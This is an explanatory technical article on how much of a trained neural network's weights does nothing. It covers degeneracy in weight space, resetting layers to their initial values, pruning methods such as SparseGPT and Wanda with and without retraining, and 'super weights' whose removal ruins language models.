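# How much of a trained neural network's weights does nothing

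## What it means for a weight to do nothing, and how such weights arise

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training starts them at small random values and changes them step by step until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A small language model has tens of millions of weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. Since about 1990, engineers have found that they can delete many of a trained network's weights, or round them coarsely, and still get almost the same outputs. The size of this dispensable part matters to anyone who pays to run the models. It also matters in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, because researchers don't need to explain weights that do nothing.

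Published estimates of what fraction of a network's weights is dispensable vary widely, in large part because experimenters count different things and have different standards for "almost the same".

In most layers of a network, the weights form a matrix W. The layer receives a list of numbers, its input activations, and the entry in row i and column j of W sets how strongly input j contributes to output i. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input directions it responds to, which equals the number of independent output directions it can produce. A column vector times a row vector gives a matrix of rank one. Writing the weights of all the matrices in one long column gives the parameter vector, a point in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. A direction in weight space is a change to many weights at once, in fixed proportions.

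Training lowers a loss, a number that is larger when the model's outputs are worse. For language models the usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next token (roughly, a word), averaged over a text. To compare an altered model with the original, researchers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/q) under the original's predictions, where p is the original's probability for a token and q is the altered model's. It is zero only when the two models give the same probabilities. An alteration that improves some predictions and worsens others can leave cross-entropy unchanged but still raise the KL divergence above zero.

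The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The slope of the loss is zero at a minimum, so a small change δ to the weights from that point has no first-order effect and raises the loss by ΔL ≈ ½δᵀHδ. Real training runs stop somewhat short of a minimum, so *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) uses a different loss, the squared distance between the outputs of the altered network and those of the trained network. This loss is zero at the trained weights, which is its lowest possible value, so the first-order term vanishes exactly. Where H has an eigenvalue of zero or nearly zero, the weights can move in the corresponding direction with hardly any effect on the network's behaviour, and the presence of such directions is called degeneracy.

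### Which inputs, what tolerance, what replacement

A part of a network's weights is functionally irrelevant if removing or changing it alters the outputs by no more than a given tolerance on a given set of inputs. The claim that a weight does nothing has a definite meaning only if it specifies the tolerance, the inputs, and what replaces the removed part.

Whether a weight is idle depends on the set of inputs, called the reference distribution. Weights that matter only for French text are idle on a reference distribution of English text. A small sample can also make weights look idle when they are not. Matveev and colleagues examined image classifiers with 10 outputs on a probe set of 10,000 images, which gives 100,000 output numbers. Their largest classifier has 152,970 weights. The rank of the Hessian cannot exceed the number of outputs measured, so at least 52,970 directions in weight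 space must appear free on this probe set, regardless of what the network computes. Some of these directions might well matter on other images.

Whether a weight counts as doing nothing depends as much on what is measured as on how much change is allowed. If removing weights lowers a classifier's probability for the right label from 0.99 to 0.6, its accuracy stays the same, but its cross-entropy on that image rises from 0.01 to 0.51. Someone who measures accuracy will therefore find more idle weights than someone who measures cross-entropy or KL divergence.

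The most common replacement is zero, and setting part of a network to zero is called ablation. Some experimenters instead use fresh random numbers or the values the weights had before training. Others delete a weight and then adjust the remaining ones to compensate, which can greatly change how many weights seem to do nothing. Matveev and colleagues removed neurons one at a time from small regression networks of increasing width. The number of weights they had to keep grew with the network's width when they left the other weights alone, but not when they recomputed the output layer by least squares after each removal. They call this refit a substantial intervention, since the output layer holds about half of these networks' weights.

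### Two weights and three counts

A network with one input and two weights shows why counts of idle weights differ. Let y = (w₁ + w₂)x, and suppose training ended at w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, so the output is 2x. Setting w₂ to zero changes the output to 3x, and setting w₁ to zero changes it to −x, so neither weight is idle by this test. But adding any amount to w₁ and subtracting the same amount from w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so the direction (1, −1) is free. Moving along it to w₁ = 2 brings w₂ to 0, and w₂ can then be removed without changing the output.

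The Hessian gives the same result. With half the squared error as the loss, and inputs scaled so that x² averages 1, every entry of H is 1, and the increase in loss, ½δᵀHδ, equals ½(δ₁ + δ₂)². Deleting w₂ alone, with δ = (0, 1), raises the loss by ½. Deleting it and lowering w₁ by 1 makes δ = (−1, 1), which leaves the loss unchanged.

How much of this network is superfluous depends on what we count. If we count single weights, changed one at a time while the others stay fixed, none of it is. If we count directions in weight space, half of it is, since one of the two directions has no effect. We can also count the bits needed to store the weights. Suppose the slope lies between −4 and 4 and the user accepts an error of 0.125. Stored as one number, the slope needs 32 levels, which is 5 bits. Stored as two weights over the same range, it needs 64 levels for each, or 12 bits in all, because the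 two rounding errors can add up. Training software often keeps 32 bits per weight, or 64 for the pair, so most of the stored bits are superfluous.

In a large network these counts can differ greatly, and one cannot be converted into another. A weight that cannot be deleted may still need only a few bits. A network may have many free directions but hardly any free single weights, if each free direction combines all the weights. Free directions also do not directly make the network smaller because, as Matveev and colleagues point out, writing down one such direction takes as many numbers as the network has weights.

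### Where idle weight comes from

Some weights do nothing because the inputs never reach them. If the activations x that enter a matrix W have no component along some direction v, so that vᵀx = 0 on the whole reference distribution, then any rank-one matrix uvᵀ can be added to W without effect, since (W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + u(vᵀx) = Wx. The vector u is arbitrary, so in a matrix with 3,072 outputs a single unused input direction frees 3,072 directions in weight space. The simplest example is an image corner that is black in every picture, where the weights on its pixels always multiply zero. More often the activations vary a little along v. The effect of uvᵀ is then proportionally small, and whether it counts as nothing depends on the tolerance. On any single input, the unused part is larger still. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) start from this observation in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*,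 their work on parameter decomposition, which writes a network's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which are needed for any one input. They add the case of a neuron that stays at zero on an input, so that its outgoing weights have no effect there.

Duplicated and cancelling weights are a larger version of the two-weight example. If two neurons respond identically to every input, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one neuron can be removed if its outgoing weights are added to the other's. If the two neurons' contributions cancel, they can be removed only together. Bushnaq and colleagues count both cancelling parts as important because they require that irrelevant parts be removable in any combination. An experimenter who tests only joint removal would count both as doing nothing.

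Some training methods encourage duplication. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step, which trains the network not to rely on any one of them. Wang and Tu (2020), in *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components*, trained translation models with dropout rates from 0 to 0.5 and found fewer dispensable components at the lower rates. They also found fewer when they increased the training data from 5 million to 20 million sentence pairs. This suggests that a network uses more of its components when it has more to learn, though these experiments tested whole components, not single weights.

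Symmetries of the architecture add further free directions, which exist whatever the data. A ReLU neuron outputs its input sum when that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the network's function. Matveev and colleagues show that each such neuron contributes one free direction, (w_in, b, −w_out). This is a small share of the neuron's parameters. It is one dimension out of 21 in their regression networks, and would be one out of 1,537 in a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs. Neurons with GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU common in language models, lack this exact symmetry. Attention layers have a larger one, because the value and output matrices of an attention head act only through their product. This gives a head of dimension 128 a total of 128² = 16,384 free directions.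 These symmetries don't by themselves make a weight deletable. In a ReLU neuron, for example, moving c towards zero shrinks the incoming weights but makes the outgoing ones grow without limit.

Finally, idle weights may be left over from the random values set at the start of training. If a weight has no influence on the loss, its gradient is zero, so only weight decay changes it. Weight decay is the common practice of shrinking all weights a little at every step. In its decoupled form, the optimiser multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate at that step and λ is the strength of the decay. Over a whole run, these factors multiply to about exp(−λΣη), where Ση is the sum of the learning rates of all the steps.

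Bushnaq and colleagues trained their language model of 67 million parameters for 100,000 steps, with λ = 0.1 and a learning rate that fell along a cosine curve from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10% of that. The learning rate averages 55% of its peak, or 1.65 × 10⁻⁴, so it sums to 16.5 over all the steps and the exponent is −1.65. Since exp(−1.65) is about 0.19, roughly 19% of the initial amplitude would survive, which is 3.7% of the initial squared size. A warm-up of 600 steps changes the exponent only in the third decimal place.

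This estimate rests on two assumptions. The first is that the weight decay was decoupled. Bushnaq and colleagues give the optimiser as Adam, and mention AdamW, its decoupled version, only for the later decomposition. In the older, coupled form, the decay is added to the gradient, and Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. A weight affected only by decay would then move towards zero by about the full learning rate at each step. One that started at 0.02 would get there within a few hundred steps, so almost nothing would remain of such weights' initial values.

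The other assumption, that no gradient acts on the weight, is rarely exactly true. Gradients fluctuate from one batch of text to the next, and because Adam rescales them, even tiny fluctuations produce steps of about the size of the learning rate. This noise adds to what remains of the initial value and may exceed it. If the gradient on a weight were pure noise, steady in size and independent from step to step, the schedule above with decoupled decay would leave a random value with a standard deviation of about 0.027. By comparison, the surviving 19% of an initial spread of 0.02, a common choice, is only 0.004. The noise figure is probably too high for most weights, since even a slight pull from the loss would hold them closer to a fixed value. Still, because of this noise, idle weights in a trained model need not resemble their initial values.

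### Putting trained layers back to their starting values

Whether trained networks really contain parts that training might as well have left alone is something experimenters can test by undoing the training of one layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, did this for a range of image classifiers. They trained a network, put a single layer back to the values it had before training, left every other layer as it was, and measured the test error without any retraining. In a harsher variant they filled the layer with fresh random values from the same distribution. Layers that withstood the treatment they called "ambient", and the others "critical". (Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2022), in the journal version under the same title, say "robust" in place of "ambient".)

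The simplest network tested had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified handwritten digits. Replacing the weights in any one layer with new random values reduced it to guessing. Resetting a layer to its original random values, from before training, did so only for the first layer and did little harm in the later ones. So the changes that training made to the later layers did almost nothing, but their original values still mattered because the rest of the network had adapted to them. A layer can therefore be reset in this way with little harm even if none of its weights can be set to zero.

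How far a layer's weights moved during training did not predict whether the layer was critical. The upper layers withstood the reset better in networks with wider hidden layers. This trend was weaker on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs that is harder to classify.

Residual networks, or ResNets, behaved differently. Most of their blocks of layers add their output to their own input, so the signal can bypass a block. Blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial values also tolerated fresh random ones, which is better evidence that the block as a whole contributes little. The error rates below are percentages from Zhang and colleagues; ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs. The single-reset figures are averages over all blocks except the first in each stage. In the last two columns, all of the averaged blocks stayed at their initial values throughout training, or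 were absent from the start.

| Network and data | Fully trained | One block reset | Blocks never trained | Blocks absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR10 | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| ResNet152, CIFAR10 | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

A reset hurts the deeper network less, and it hurts both networks more on the harder task. On ImageNet, the 152-layer network performs clearly better with untrained random blocks than without them, so even random weights helped there.

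Layers that are idle individually are usually not idle together. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient layers of a deep ResNet at once, performance collapsed, though they could reset about half of them by choosing every other block. Adding up the layers that pass individually would therefore overstate the number of idle weights. The main experiments also used neither weight decay nor batch normalisation, a standard way of rescaling activations during training, and this made the networks less accurate. ResNet50 had an error of 34.8% on ImageNet, compared with 25.0% when both were used. Networks trained with both still had ambient and critical layers. A follow-up, *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019), reset single convolutional modules of a ResNet rather than whole blocks and also found both kinds.

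Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, also have residual connections, and the pattern partly carries over to them. In *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training*, Zhou, Guliani and colleagues (2021) reset the layers of Conformers, speech-recognition models that combine transformer layers with convolutions. Resetting layers to their initial values did slightly less harm than resetting them to fresh random ones. Over five training runs at each of three sizes, from 10 million to 119 million parameters, the larger models had more resettable layers, and the same layers tended to be resettable across runs. Batch normalisation weakened the effect here, but group normalisation, a related technique, preserved it.

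Wang and Tu measured how far each component of their translation models could move back towards its initial weights before the translation score, BLEU, fell by 0.5. The self-attention layers of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the translation, could move back furthest. The decoder's feed-forward layers were the most important overall, yet some of the lowest ones failed when fully reset and recovered once part of the learned change was restored. A test that only reset layers fully would have classed those as critical. Wang and Tu also removed whole components, and again the combined effect was not the sum of the individual effects. Removing three or four together caused no loss, but removing more did significant damage. The trained English–German model therefore needed its seven least important components, but a new model trained without them scored 27.60, against 27.56 for the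 full model.

Studies disagree about which layers of a language model matter. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that deleting any layer but the first hardly raises perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that in the 30-layer model SmolLM2-135M, removing the first layer changed perplexity by 0.0%, while removing the twelfth raised it by more than 63,000%. Both experiments remove a layer's contribution without substituting anything for it, so the choice of replacement does not explain the conflict. Models may differ in which layers they need, and estimating the share of idle layers in general would require testing many more of them.

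Training the model further after the reset tests something different again, because the other weights can then adjust. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that resetting any single layer of BERT, an early language model, to fresh random values made little difference after fine-tuning, except for the first layer on one of three tasks. The layers may hold redundant information, or the neighbouring layers may have guided the reset layer's relearning. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) finds much more damage in a model that had a head start from training on 100 million words of English. Resetting its first layer before training on a further 30 million words wiped out 70% of the head start, but transplanting that layer alone into an untrained model carried over only 14%. The attention heads above the layer depend on it, and it is of little use without them,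 so its share of the head start can't be given as a single percentage.

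## Pruning: how many single weights can be deleted

Pruning deletes individual weights by setting them to zero, so it can find idle weights scattered among useful ones, which resetting a whole layer cannot do. The fraction of weights deleted is called the sparsity, and the fraction kept is the density. If the network's outputs stay within the tolerance, the deleted weights were dispensable as a group, at least on the inputs tested.

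Nobody can test every combination of weights to delete. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 17 million entries, and the number of ways to delete half of them has about five million digits. Experimenters therefore give each weight a score that estimates how much damage deleting it would do, and delete the weights with the lowest scores. How many they can delete depends heavily on how they calculate the score.

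### From magnitude to curvature

Magnitude pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. It needs no data, but it ignores the size of the inputs. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0.02 and w₂ = 1. Magnitude pruning deletes w₁ first, but if x₁ is typically 100 times as large as x₂, w₁ contributes twice as much to the output as w₂. Large language models do have a few activations that are about 100 times larger than the rest.

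Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla proposed in 1989, estimates how deleting weights affects the loss. It uses the quadratic approximation from the previous section, ΔL ≈ ½δᵀHδ, which assumes the trained network is at a minimum. Deleting weight i means setting δᵢ = −wᵢ, so deleting a set of weights changes the loss by about ½ΣΣ Hᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ, summed over all pairs i, j in the set. Optimal Brain Damage keeps only the terms with i = j, which gives each weight its own score, or saliency, of ½Hᵢᵢwᵢ². A large weight can have a low saliency if the loss is nearly flat in that weight's direction.

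The dropped terms describe how deletions interact. In the two-weight network of the previous section, w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 and every entry of H is 1. The scores are 4.5 and 0.5, so the predicted loss increase from deleting both weights is 5. The true increase is 2, because the two weights partly cancel.

Optimal Brain Surgeon (Hassibi and colleagues, 1993) keeps the interactions between weights and also adjusts the remaining weights. It finds the change δ that deletes weight m with the smallest estimated increase in loss by minimising ½δᵀHδ subject to δₘ = −wₘ. The solution is δ = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) H⁻¹eₘ, where eₘ has a 1 in position m and zeros elsewhere, and the estimated increase in loss is wₘ² / (2[H⁻¹]ₘₘ).

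Suppose a neuron has two inputs of unit variance with a correlation of 0.9, and the loss is half the squared error. Deleting a weight of 1 and changing nothing else raises the loss by 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon also adds 0.9 to the other weight, which reduces the increase to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.095. More than four-fifths of the deleted weight's apparent importance therefore came from keeping the other weight fixed.

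Both methods use a quadratic approximation that is accurate only for small changes, and deleting a large weight is a large change. Optimal Brain Surgeon is also far too large a computation for a modern model, because with seven billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

### One layer at a time

SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023), designed for models with more than 100 billion weights, avoids this problem by treating each layer separately. Given a layer with weight matrix W and inputs X from a sample of text, it looks for a sparse matrix Ŵ that keeps ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, so that the layer's output barely changes. For each row of W, this error is exactly quadratic, with a Hessian proportional to XXᵀ, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula applies without approximation.

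All rows of a weight matrix start with the same Hessian, but once different rows lose different weights, each needs its own matrix inverse. For a matrix with d rows and d columns, the computation grows as d⁴. SparseGPT goes through the columns from left to right and adjusts only the weights to the right of a deleted weight to compensate for it. All rows can then share one sequence of inverses, and the computation grows as d³. SparseGPT pruned OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, in under 4.5 hours on one graphics processor.

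Wanda, the method of Sun and colleagues, is simpler still. It scores the weight from input j to output i by |Wᵢⱼ|·‖Xⱼ‖, the size of the weight times the norm of its input over the sample. If correlations between inputs are ignored, SparseGPT's criterion reduces to the square of this score. Wanda's criterion amounts to Optimal Brain Damage applied to the layer's output error instead of the loss. Wanda deletes the same fraction of weights from every row and doesn't change the remaining weights.

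Neither method accounts for how later layers use a layer's output, so an error that has no effect on later layers counts as much as one that changes the prediction. *The Unseen Frontier* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) adds that small errors in each layer can compound into a large error in the final output.

Some recent work again scores weights by their effect on the loss of the whole model. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the 1989 saliency but replaces Hᵢᵢ with the weight's average squared gradient, which approximates Hᵢᵢ in a trained model. The Adam optimiser keeps a running average of this quantity, so computing the score during retraining takes almost no extra computation. The score also allows a single threshold for the whole network, which magnitude does not, because typical weight sizes differ from one kind of matrix to another. In OPT-125M, a small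 language model, a common magnitude threshold at 70% sparsity removed nearly all the weights in some attention matrices.

| Criterion | Information used | Score of a weight w | Adjusts other weights | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | The weights | Size of w | No | Inputs and loss |
| Optimal Brain Damage | Curvature of the loss along each weight | ½Hᵢᵢw² | No | Interactions between weights |
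| Optimal Brain Surgeon | Full Hessian of the loss | w² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) | Yes | Effects beyond the quadratic approximation |
| SparseGPT | Inputs to each layer | w² / [H⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, with H = XXᵀ | Yes, within the row | Later layers |
| Wanda | Norm of each input | Size of w times norm of its input | No | Correlated inputs, later layers |

### Deleting weights without retraining

One-shot pruning deletes weights from a trained network without retraining it, so it comes closest to testing whether the existing weights do anything.

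In image classifiers, sparsities of 90% or more were common before large language models, but usually with retraining. Sparsities are lower for one-shot pruning, which skips retraining. In *Effective Model Pruning*, Wang, Guralnik and colleagues (2026) deleted the smallest weights in several classifiers, reaching sparsities between 43% and 62%, and the loss changed by about 0.1 or less. In several cases the loss fell, as in VGG16, a convolutional network, where it went from 0.42 to 0.32 at 59% sparsity. The outputs had clearly changed, so the deletion might have failed a test that compared them with the original outputs, even though it passes a test of the loss.

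Magnitude pruning works poorly on large language models. Frantar and Alistarh found that it preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only up to 10% sparsity and ruined the model beyond 30%. Their own method, SparseGPT, removed 60% of the weights, more than 100 billion, with a negligible rise in perplexity.

Pruning harms smaller models more. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA-2 models with Wanda and measured average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks. The 70-billion-parameter model went from 67.08% to 67.03%, but the 7-billion model fell from 59.71% to 56.24%. Perplexity shows the damage to the smaller model more clearly. The perplexities below, from Lee and colleagues, are for LLaMA-2-7B on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The intact model's perplexity is 5.47. ALPS is a later layer-wise method, and a dash means the calculation gave no finite value.

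| One-shot method | 50% deleted | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 16.03 | 1,924 | 50,000 | – | – |
| Wanda | 6.92 | 10.79 | 76.32 | 4,096 | 20,000 |
| SparseGPT | 7.01 | 10.20 | 27.12 | 107.3 | 1,430 |
| ALPS | 6.86 | 9.33 | 19.39 | 48.43 | 248.8 |

Even at 50% sparsity, the model is noticeably worse. Its perplexity rises from 5.47 to 6.92, which adds 0.24 to the cross-entropy, about twice the gap between the intact 7-billion and 13-billion models. None of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues compared kept the perplexity within 20% of the original at this sparsity. Half of this model's weights can therefore be deleted only if a large increase in perplexity is acceptable. Adjusting the remaining weights made no difference at 50%, where Wanda and SparseGPT are level, but it made a large difference at 70%.

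Wang and colleagues propose a rule that would set the removable fraction without choosing a tolerance. They add up the scores of all weights, square the total, and divide it by the sum of the squared scores. The result is the number of weights to keep. With each weight's magnitude as its score, the rule deleted 36.6% of the weights on average in seven LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models and raised perplexity by 0.75.

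The 36.6% figure is probably weak evidence of what these models compute. The rule deletes 36.3% (1 − 2/π) of any large set of numbers drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, so it would often delete about the same share of freshly initialised weights. The measured rise in perplexity is evidence about the models, but the threshold mostly reflects the shape of the weight distribution.

### What retraining changes

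Much larger fractions of the weights can be deleted if the remaining ones are trained further. BEST, the method of Jang and colleagues, combines their saliency score with gradual deletion and trains the model throughout on 524 million tokens of text. ELSA, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains on 67 million tokens and gradually moves the weights towards a sparse copy of themselves. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents ETAPS, which also deletes weights gradually and uses the same 67 million tokens, but adjusts only a small fraction of the weights. The table again gives WikiText-2 perplexity for LLaMA-2-7B.

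| Method | Training tokens | 70% deleted | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELSA | 67 million | 13.20 | 26.97 | 38.91 | 55.94 |
| ETAPS | 67 million | 10.99 | 20.98 | 28.56 | 46.13 |
| BEST | 67 million | 12.58 | 18.84 | 24.34 | 41.05 |
| Magnitude, then retraining | 524 million | 7.72 | 13.18 | 20.52 | 50.40 |
| SparseGPT, then retraining | 524 million | 7.74 | 13.41 | 18.75 | 35.53 |
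| BEST | 524 million | 7.52 | 11.60 | 13.48 | 19.67 |

With perplexity limited to 13.5, the highest tested sparsity is 60% for SparseGPT, 70% for ELSA, and 95% for BEST with the longer training. One-shot magnitude pruning does not reach even 50%. All four results are for the same trained network and test text.

The row for magnitude pruning shows how much of this is due to retraining. Deleting the smallest 70% of the weights drives the perplexity into the tens of thousands, so the deleted weights were in use. After retraining, the perplexity is 7.72, slightly better than SparseGPT's 7.74. Retraining can also reverse the order of the methods. Wanda is far better than magnitude pruning without retraining, but at 90% sparsity with retraining, Jang and colleagues measured 15.61 for Wanda and 13.18 for magnitude pruning. A good result after retraining therefore shows that the remaining weights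 can be trained to compute nearly the same function, not that the deleted weights did nothing.

The remaining weights do matter, however. The 524 million tokens are about 0.03% of the two trillion on which Meta trained LLaMA-2, far too few to teach a language model from nothing. The starting point also affects the result. When Randrianantenaina and colleagues applied the same recovery procedure to two versions of the model with 99% of the weights deleted, the version pruned by Wanda reached a perplexity of 160 and the one pruned by SparseGPT reached 92. Deleting weights gradually also helps. At 90% sparsity, Jang and colleagues got a perplexity of 11.60 with gradual deletion and 14.11 when they used their score to make all the deletions in one step before retraining. At 70% sparsity, the difference was only 0.01.

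ETAPS lies between the one-shot and the retrained results. In LLaMA-2-7B, it can change about 80 million of the 6.5 billion weights it may delete. At 90% sparsity about 650 million weights survive, so at least 87% of the survivors keep their original values. The perplexity is 20.98, compared with 1,369 for one-shot SparseGPT in the same study. A tenth of the original weights, most of them unchanged, can thus form a working language model if a small minority of them are adjusted, though that model is much worse than the original.

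How much worse a pruned model performs depends on the measure. On the seven multiple-choice tasks, where guessing would score about 36%, the intact LLaMA-2-7B scores 59.7%. Pruned with BEST, it scores 52.1% at 70% sparsity and 42.3% at 90%. At 90%, it has therefore lost nearly three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. Other abilities, such as multi-step arithmetic, decline at lower sparsity. Larger models can also reach 90% sparsity, and Randrianantenaina and colleagues report a perplexity of 11.69 for LLaMA-2-70B at that level.

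To check whether pruning with retraining shows only that a smaller network can learn the task, we can compare the pruned network with a small one trained in the ordinary way. Jang and colleagues pruned OPT-1.3B by 90.5%, to about the size of OPT-125M. The pruned model had a perplexity of 25.23, compared with 27.60 for the small one. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, cut by two-thirds, had a perplexity of 12.03, compared with 12.87 for the ordinary 0.5-billion model. The pruned models were better in both cases, but only slightly. These results suggest that 90% sparsity with retraining is about as much evidence of how small a language model can be as of how much of the large one was idle.

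### Neurons, heads and layers

Deleting scattered weights, as in all the results so far, is called unstructured pruning. Structured pruning removes whole components. Width pruning removes neurons or attention heads, and depth pruning removes layers. The model then has smaller or fewer matrices, so ordinary hardware runs it faster.

Structured pruning, which deletes weights in whole groups such as columns or layers, removes a much smaller fraction for the same damage. ResNet50 can lose 90% of its single weights with retraining, but Frantar and Alistarh note that removing more than half of it in whole columns without losing accuracy is difficult even with extensive retraining. In language models, even smaller cuts do damage. In *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (2025), Liu, Ning and colleagues removed 20% of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with several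 structured methods and no retraining. Perplexity rose from 11.3 to 15.8 with the best method and to 60.9 with the worst. In *PIP* (2025), a study of layer-level pruning, OPT-6.7B's perplexity rose from 13.2 to 15.6 with 12.5% removed and to 35.3 with 31.2% removed.

GPT-2, an early language model, has 144 attention heads. When Wang and colleagues removed three, perplexity rose by 1%. Removing ten, chosen by a different score, raised it by 6.5%. Very few whole heads in this model do nothing, even if some of the weights inside them do nothing.

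The arrangement of the deleted weights matters in itself, even under a less drastic constraint. Some graphics processors can speed up a matrix if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which forces the deletions to be spread evenly. Lee and colleagues applied Wanda to LLaMA-2-7B at 50% sparsity under three rules. Perplexity was 6.92 when Wanda could choose freely within each row, 8.60 with four zeros in every eight weights, and 12.13 with two in every four.

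If half the weights of a matrix are idle but randomly placed, a row with 4,096 weights has practically no chance of being entirely idle. Figures for neurons, heads and layers therefore can't be used to estimate how many weights are idle.

The amount that structured pruning with retraining can remove also depends on the task. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) reports that 30–50% of a language model can be removed with little loss when the rest is trained to turn texts into vectors for search and comparison. This task doesn't involve writing text, so part of what the model learned for that purpose is no longer needed.

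### Where pruned networks collapse

As a network loses more of its weights, its performance often stays nearly level and then drops steeply. Pesce, He and Caldarelli (February 2026) examined this drop in unusual detail in *Phase Transitions in Neural Networks Pruning*. They trained a four-layer fully connected network and a five-layer convolutional one on two sets of handwritten characters. They then deleted the smallest weights in 5,000 equal steps, fine-tuning after each step. They could delete up to 98% of the connections with little effect on performance. The fully connected network's performance collapsed when about 1% of its connections were left, and slightly earlier on the harder data.

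Pesce and colleagues liken this to a phase transition in physics, such as the point at which a network of pipes has lost so many links that water can no longer cross it. They describe the accuracy near the critical density p_c by a power law, (p − p_c)^μ. They suggest that the behaviour is universal, but they tested only two small networks on two easy tasks, and the data for one of the four combinations were too noisy to give a reliable exponent. Without fine-tuning, performance fell quickly and the transition was hard to see, so the critical density of 1% applies to pruning combined with retraining.

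The same is true of larger models, which collapse at very different sparsities. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) reports a collapse at about 60% sparsity for a vision transformer, with the damage concentrated in a few layers. In LLaMA-2-7B, one-shot magnitude pruning fails between 50% and 60%. One-shot SparseGPT deteriorates steeply from 70% on. With BEST, perplexity rises only from 13.48 to 19.67 between 95% and 99%, so there is no comparable collapse even at 99%. Lee and colleagues had already argued that the pruning methods caused the "sparsity wall" at 50–60%, and the later results support them.

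When whole layers are removed, the point at which performance collapses seems to depend on where in the network the model's answer forms. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) tracks how strongly the intermediate activations favour the correct option of a multiple-choice question. This preference appears abruptly, for example at layer 18 in Llama3-8B and at layer 30 in Qwen3-4B. Removing layers before the transition causes a collapse, while removing later ones does limited harm. Models with later transitions could lose fewer layers, with a correlation of −0.96 across the models tested.

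### Single weights that ruin a model

Deleting very few weights can destroy a language model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2025), Yu and colleagues identified individual weights whose removal raises perplexity by orders of magnitude. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag deleted the weights at the published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-7B rose from 9.6 to about 42,000. Its accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, because choosing among four given answers is much easier than producing text.

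Most of these weights are in the last matrix of a feed-forward layer, where, on almost any input, they produce the extremely large activations mentioned earlier. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that produced the largest spikes on each of 1,000 text samples.

Size alone does not identify a super weight. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the largest weights in five other models, with no measurable effect. Those models may or may not have super weights elsewhere.

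Super weights make averages misleading, because a model may tolerate losing half its weights but fail if it loses a handful of super weights. Randomly deleting half the weights would spare a given set of five super weights only once in 32 attempts, so a random test could make every weight look necessary. A score that includes the size of the inputs, like Wanda's, is likely to protect super weights because they have such a large effect on the layer's output.

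### What a pruning figure bounds

If a network stays within the tolerance after one-shot pruning sets 60% of its weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged, then at least 60% can be removed together on that reference distribution. A better search might find more. The result doesn't establish that these particular weights are the idle ones, since another method may delete a different 60%. For instance, if two duplicate neurons have small outgoing weights, it may be possible to remove either one but not both.

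If the method also adjusts or retrains the other weights, the bound instead limits how many non-zero weights a network needs to approximate the function after that amount of adjustment. This count can exclude weights that were essential in the original network, because changes to the other weights have compensated for their removal.

A failed pruning attempt is only weak evidence that a network needs the deleted weights, because finding the best set to delete is computationally intractable even for one layer, and every practical method may miss good solutions. Magnitude pruning failed on OPT-175B beyond 30% sparsity, but SparseGPT showed that 60% of the weights could be deleted. *LEAP* (Mozaffari, Hourri and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient descent on the whole model's loss to choose which weights to delete. At 50% and 60% sparsity, its accuracy was on average 2.59 points higher than that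 of the best layer-wise method tested, so some of the accuracy lost with the layer-wise method came from a poor choice of weights.

Even a perfect search for deletable weights would miss some idle capacity. The two-weight network, for example, has a free direction but no weight that can be deleted on its own. A weight that remains after every attempt at pruning may be essential or may only be compensating for another weight that the network could also do without.

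## Lottery tickets: what sparse subnetworks show

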